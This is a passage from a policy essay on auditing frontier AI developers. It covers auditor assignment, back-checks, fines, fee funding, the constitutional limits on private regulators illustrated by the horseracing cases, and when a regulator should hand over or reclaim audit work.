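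The totals depend most on how long a danger test takes. If each test took four months instead of two, the back-checks would need 17 person-years and assigned audits 42 in total, more than the regulator has. The regulator would then have to repeat fewer tests or pay outside teams to repeat them, as engineering colleges did in the Gujarat experiment.

### Which packages deter violations

Suppose again that a developer saves $50 million by breaking a rule and that a competent inspector spots 60 percent of violations.

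When developers choose their own auditors, a lenient auditor faces no penalty. I assume that auditors still report half of the problems they spot. This is generous, since the auditors that plants chose in Gujarat reported only about one in eight breaches of the limit on airborne particles.

Back-checks alone would not solve this. If the regulator repeats a fifth of the work and spots 60 percent of violations, it exposes 12 percent of lies. An auditor with two equally valuable customers could lose half its business by writing a harsh report, so a 12 percent chance of losing its licence, and with it all its business, is too small a threat. With a lottery, a developer can't take its business elsewhere, but it can still hint at a job or a later consulting contract. If such favours are worth 5 percent of what the auditor would lose with its licence, the 12 percent risk is enough to make honesty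 the better choice. I assume that 90 percent of the violations auditors spot would then reach the regulator, since some auditors will miscalculate.

The table also assumes that rewards lead insiders to report 30 percent of violations, independently of the auditors. Nobody has good evidence for this number. The table leaves out false accusations and the violations that only a back-check would find, and it assumes that the regulator always imposes the full fine.

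| Package | Chance that the regulator learns of a violation | Fine needed to deter a $50m saving |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-chosen audits | 30% | $167m |
| Assigned audits | 54% | $93m |
| Assigned audits with rewards | 68% | $74m |
| Direct inspection, 110 staff | 60% | $83m |
| Direct inspection, 40 staff | 12% | $417m |

No package deters much when fines are low. Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation, which would deter only violations that save the developer $680,000 or less, even under assigned audits with rewards. Switching from developer-chosen audits to assigned audits with rewards slightly more than doubles the expected penalty, while raising the fine from $1 million to $100 million multiplies it by a hundred. A legislature with time for only one reform should raise the fines.

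The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day would add up to enough after 74 days under assigned audits with rewards, and after 167 days under developer-chosen audits. But a developer that skips a test before a release may argue that it broke the rule on only one day. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover works well for the largest companies. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could owe $300 million, which is enough under every package except direct inspection by 40 people. A developer with $1 billion could owe only $30 million, which isn't enough under any of them.

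Low fines also leave too little money for percentage rewards, so the regulator would have to pay insiders fixed awards from the levy instead.

Rewards are still worth four person-years because back-checks do little to deter bribery. If the fine is $100 million and back-checks expose 12 percent of lies, a bribe can leave both sides better off unless the auditor has more than about $730 million to lose. No specialist testing company has that much at stake. The risk that an employee will report the deal is a better deterrent, as are criminal penalties for the people who make it.

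Among the packages that 40 people can run, assigned audits with rewards are the best choice. But about a third of violations would still escape notice, which is too many for the worst dangers. The regulator could test for one of these dangers itself, such as help with biological weapons. Testing all ten developers once a year would take about 20 person-years and bring the regulator to nearly 60 people. Developers that release several major models a year would need more tests.

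### Paying for public inspectors with fees

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply for approval of a new drug. The fee now exceeds $4 million for an application with clinical data, and the company pays it even if the agency rejects the drug. Fees cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. They let the FDA hire many more reviewers, and decisions became much faster. They also help pay for technical specialists, who make up more than 70 percent of the agency's auditing teams, according to Stein and colleagues.

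In return, the industry gained influence. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the paper's data.

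A fee-funded AI regulator of 110 people would cost ten developers an average of $4.4 million each. This would be trivial for Alphabet but nearly 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, so each developer's share would have to depend on its size. Any formula will attract lawsuits. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) describes a lawsuit against the private body that polices American horse racing, which had weighted its fees by prize money. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", and the body now charges for each horse that starts a race. An AI regulator should publish the reasons for its formula before it sends the first bill.

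### What should stay public

The state should keep four tasks even if it delegates most of the inspecting.

The regulator should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, for example, somebody has to decide how many new medicines justify a small chance of an epidemic, and whoever decides should answer to voters. Auditors can still propose the tests, as long as the regulator can change them.

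The state should also issue emergency orders. An official may have secret intelligence that an auditor can't see, and can act on a preliminary judgement that a court later reviews. A private auditor would hesitate to stop a model, because a mistake could bring a ruinous lawsuit. A dishonest auditor could threaten to stop a model unless the developer paid.

Sanctions raise the same conflict of interest. An auditor that kept part of the fine would gain by reporting violations that didn't exist, while one that hoped to work for the developer would be lenient. So the regulator should decide whether to pursue a case, and a court should hear any appeal.

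The regulator should also license the auditors, run the lottery that assigns them and choose which tests to repeat. These jobs take few people, but whoever does them controls the system. If an association of auditors did them instead, it would be reluctant to expel its own members, particularly the large ones that provided most of its funding.

Private firms can do most of the rest, including framework checks, security audits and benchmark tests. The regulator should run its own tests when they involve classified information or when the results could help an attacker.

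### The constitutional limit on private regulators

In the United States, the Constitution also limits how much power Congress can delegate. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help carry out federal law only if a government agency stays in charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court let private coal producers propose minimum prices because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

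The main dispute today is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020. In it, Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement because the FTC couldn't reject rules it merely disagreed with. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. After the ruling, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules.

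On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit accepted this repair but struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, objected that the Authority could investigate people, demand their records, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a fine later, but the fine took effect immediately unless an official paused it, and a case that a horse owner settled might never reach the FTC. Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police reviewed the tickets afterwards.

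Other courts disagree. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the law for a second time in December 2025, calling the Authority "subordinate to" the FTC. The court reasoned that the FTC can rewrite the rules on searches and hearings and reconsider every penalty from the beginning. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the law in 2024 but has to look at the case again.

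The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty. They argue that this penalty is only a recommendation, because the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. They also rely on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that let a private corporation help run a telephone and internet subsidy programme, because the corporation had to follow a federal agency's rules and the agency could review its decisions.

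The brief, filed on 28 August 2026, asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold, so the Authority could keep working in most of the region.

Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, Congress should design AI audits to pass the stricter test. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning suggests several rules:

- The regulator can change any standard or test that a private body proposes, including when it simply disagrees with the choice.
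- The regulator decides whom to investigate, and its own orders compel developers to hand over documents.
- An auditor's finding has no legal force until an official adopts it.
- The regulator can do the auditor's work itself and can remove the auditor at any time.

The last rule comes from a comparison with finance, where a private body called FINRA polices stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

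Assigned audits could satisfy these rules easily, because the auditor would work as the regulator's contractor. The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy most of them, since only the government could impose fines or suspend a model. But if the regulations under it made developers carry out whatever an IVO recommended, the IVO would come close to enforcing the law itself, so an official should review and adopt each recommendation before it becomes binding. Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets would have more trouble satisfying the rules, because the private regulators would write the detailed requirements and might also discipline their customers.

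There is a separate dispute over whether the private body's directors must be appointed the way federal officers are. The Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's directors are not federal officers because the Authority isn't part of the government. Berry (2026) disagrees in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Berry argues that the directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers because Congress gave the Authority government power. The dispute matters most for a nonprofit that would license and punish AI auditors, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Congress could avoid the problem by having a cabinet secretary appoint the nonprofit's board, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board that oversees financial auditors.

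Under the doctrine, a private body must answer to an agency, and the agency increasingly answers to the president. According to the law firm MoloLamken, the Supreme Court recently overruled the precedent that let Congress shield agencies like the FTC from presidential control, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A federal AI auditor therefore can't be fully independent of the White House. State regulators offer some protection because the doctrine limits only Congress, although state constitutions can impose their own limits.

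### When to hand over authority

A regulator should learn to run a test before it pays others to run it. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, healthcare and several other industries, public bodies first learned from continued access to firms' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time handed some of the work to private auditors.

The imagined regulator could follow the same order. In the first year, it could fully inspect two developers with its own staff, which would take 18 of its 20 free person-years. The other eight could choose their own auditors for that year, as New York's accreditation bill would allow during its first years. The regulator would then hand over one type of test at a time, once it met these conditions:

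- The regulator's staff have done the test themselves at more than one developer.
- Two teams that test the same model separately nearly always reach the same conclusion. If they don't, the regulator can't tell a lenient auditor from an honest one who disagrees.
- There are enough auditors to dismiss one. With five auditors and ten developers, each auditor needs the capacity to check two and a half developers, so that four could take over all the work.
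- The law already gives the regulator large fines, access to the auditors' files and the right to take work back without proving misconduct.

The third condition will probably be the hardest to meet. If an AI regulator set a fixed date for compulsory licensed audits, it could have to choose between a queue and lower standards, as the EU did with medical devices. Letting the date depend on how many auditors are ready would be safer.

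### When to take it back

If auditors and back-checkers repeatedly disagree on a type of test, the regulator should take that type of test back. Suppose honest, competent auditors contradict a back-check one time in ten. With ten back-checks a year, the regulator would see three or more contradictions in about 7 percent of years. If carelessness or dishonesty raised the contradiction rate to 40 percent, it would see at least three in 83 percent of years. Three contradictions a year across all auditors is therefore a reasonable trigger. Each auditor gets only about two back-checks a year, so the regulator would need to look more closely before blaming a particular firm.

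A single event should sometimes be enough for the regulator to step in. If an accident or a whistleblower reveals a serious danger that an auditor had dismissed, the regulator should immediately repeat that auditor's other tests for the same danger. It should also step in if a developer blocks an auditor's access, or if so few auditors remain that it can't do without any of them.

Another warning sign is the regulator losing so many staff that it can't finish its ten back-checks. The auditors then have less to fear, and people outside the regulator may not notice. The regulator should have to publish how many back-checks it completes each year and explain any shortfall to the legislature.

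These triggers should be in the law, because officials may face pressure to keep delegating, as Congress pressured the FAA to do before the 737 MAX crashes.

The regulator needs people to do any work it takes back. Under assigned audits with rewards, the imagined regulator has only two spare person-years, enough for one danger test at one developer. If it dismissed an auditor that covered two developers, it would have to find 18 person-years. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. The levy could pay for this pool. The regulator could later return the work in stages, as the FAA did when it and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks.

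### Objections to delegation

Regulators can lose the skill to judge their delegates. An official who spends five years only reading audit reports may no longer recognise a bad test, and the best engineers may leave for jobs where they can still examine models. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies that oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists. Back-checks are the best defence because they keep some of the staff doing technical work. In the imagined regulator, they take nine person-years, so 18 people could each spend half their time on them. Cutting back-checks to save money would make auditors less honest and the regulator less able to notice.

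The regulator may also have too few auditors to dismiss any of them, as with the four firms that audit most large American companies. Spare capacity helps, and so does a penalty short of dismissal. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with different levels and specialties. A regulator could then stop a firm from testing for cyberattacks while letting it continue to check frameworks, much as the FAA took one function away from Boeing. If only one or two teams in the world can test for a certain danger, the regulator should hire or appoint them directly, because licensing them as competitors is pointless.

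Audits could also give false comfort. A developer could advertise a good report as proof that its model is safe, and customers, investors and legislators might relax. The PIP implants carried a valid certificate for years. In the example above, the best audit package still misses about a third of violations, and an audit can't find a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Auditors should state prominently what they didn't examine, and passing an audit should not protect a developer from lawsuits. False comfort is a stronger argument against developer-chosen audits than against audits in general, since a developer that can shop around will usually have a good report to show.

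Private audits also spread dangerous information. Five audit firms would hold details of how models fail, which hackers and foreign intelligence services would want. Direct inspection would keep this information in one place, though governments suffer leaks too. Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring security clearances for the deepest tests and keeping the material on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to show an auditor, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary. A few tests, such as those that produce instructions for making a pathogen, are probably too dangerous to give to private firms.

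Finally, a regulator funded by industry fees can be captured too. If ten developers pay its whole budget, it may hesitate to close one of them down. This applies to both the levy for assigned audits and direct inspection. The FDA's experience suggests keeping the fees out of regular negotiations with the industry. A legislature could set them by a long-term formula, make every developer pay regardless of the result, and fund emergency orders and sanctions from taxes. Letting state attorneys general sue as well, as the FRONTIER Act would, is a further safeguard.
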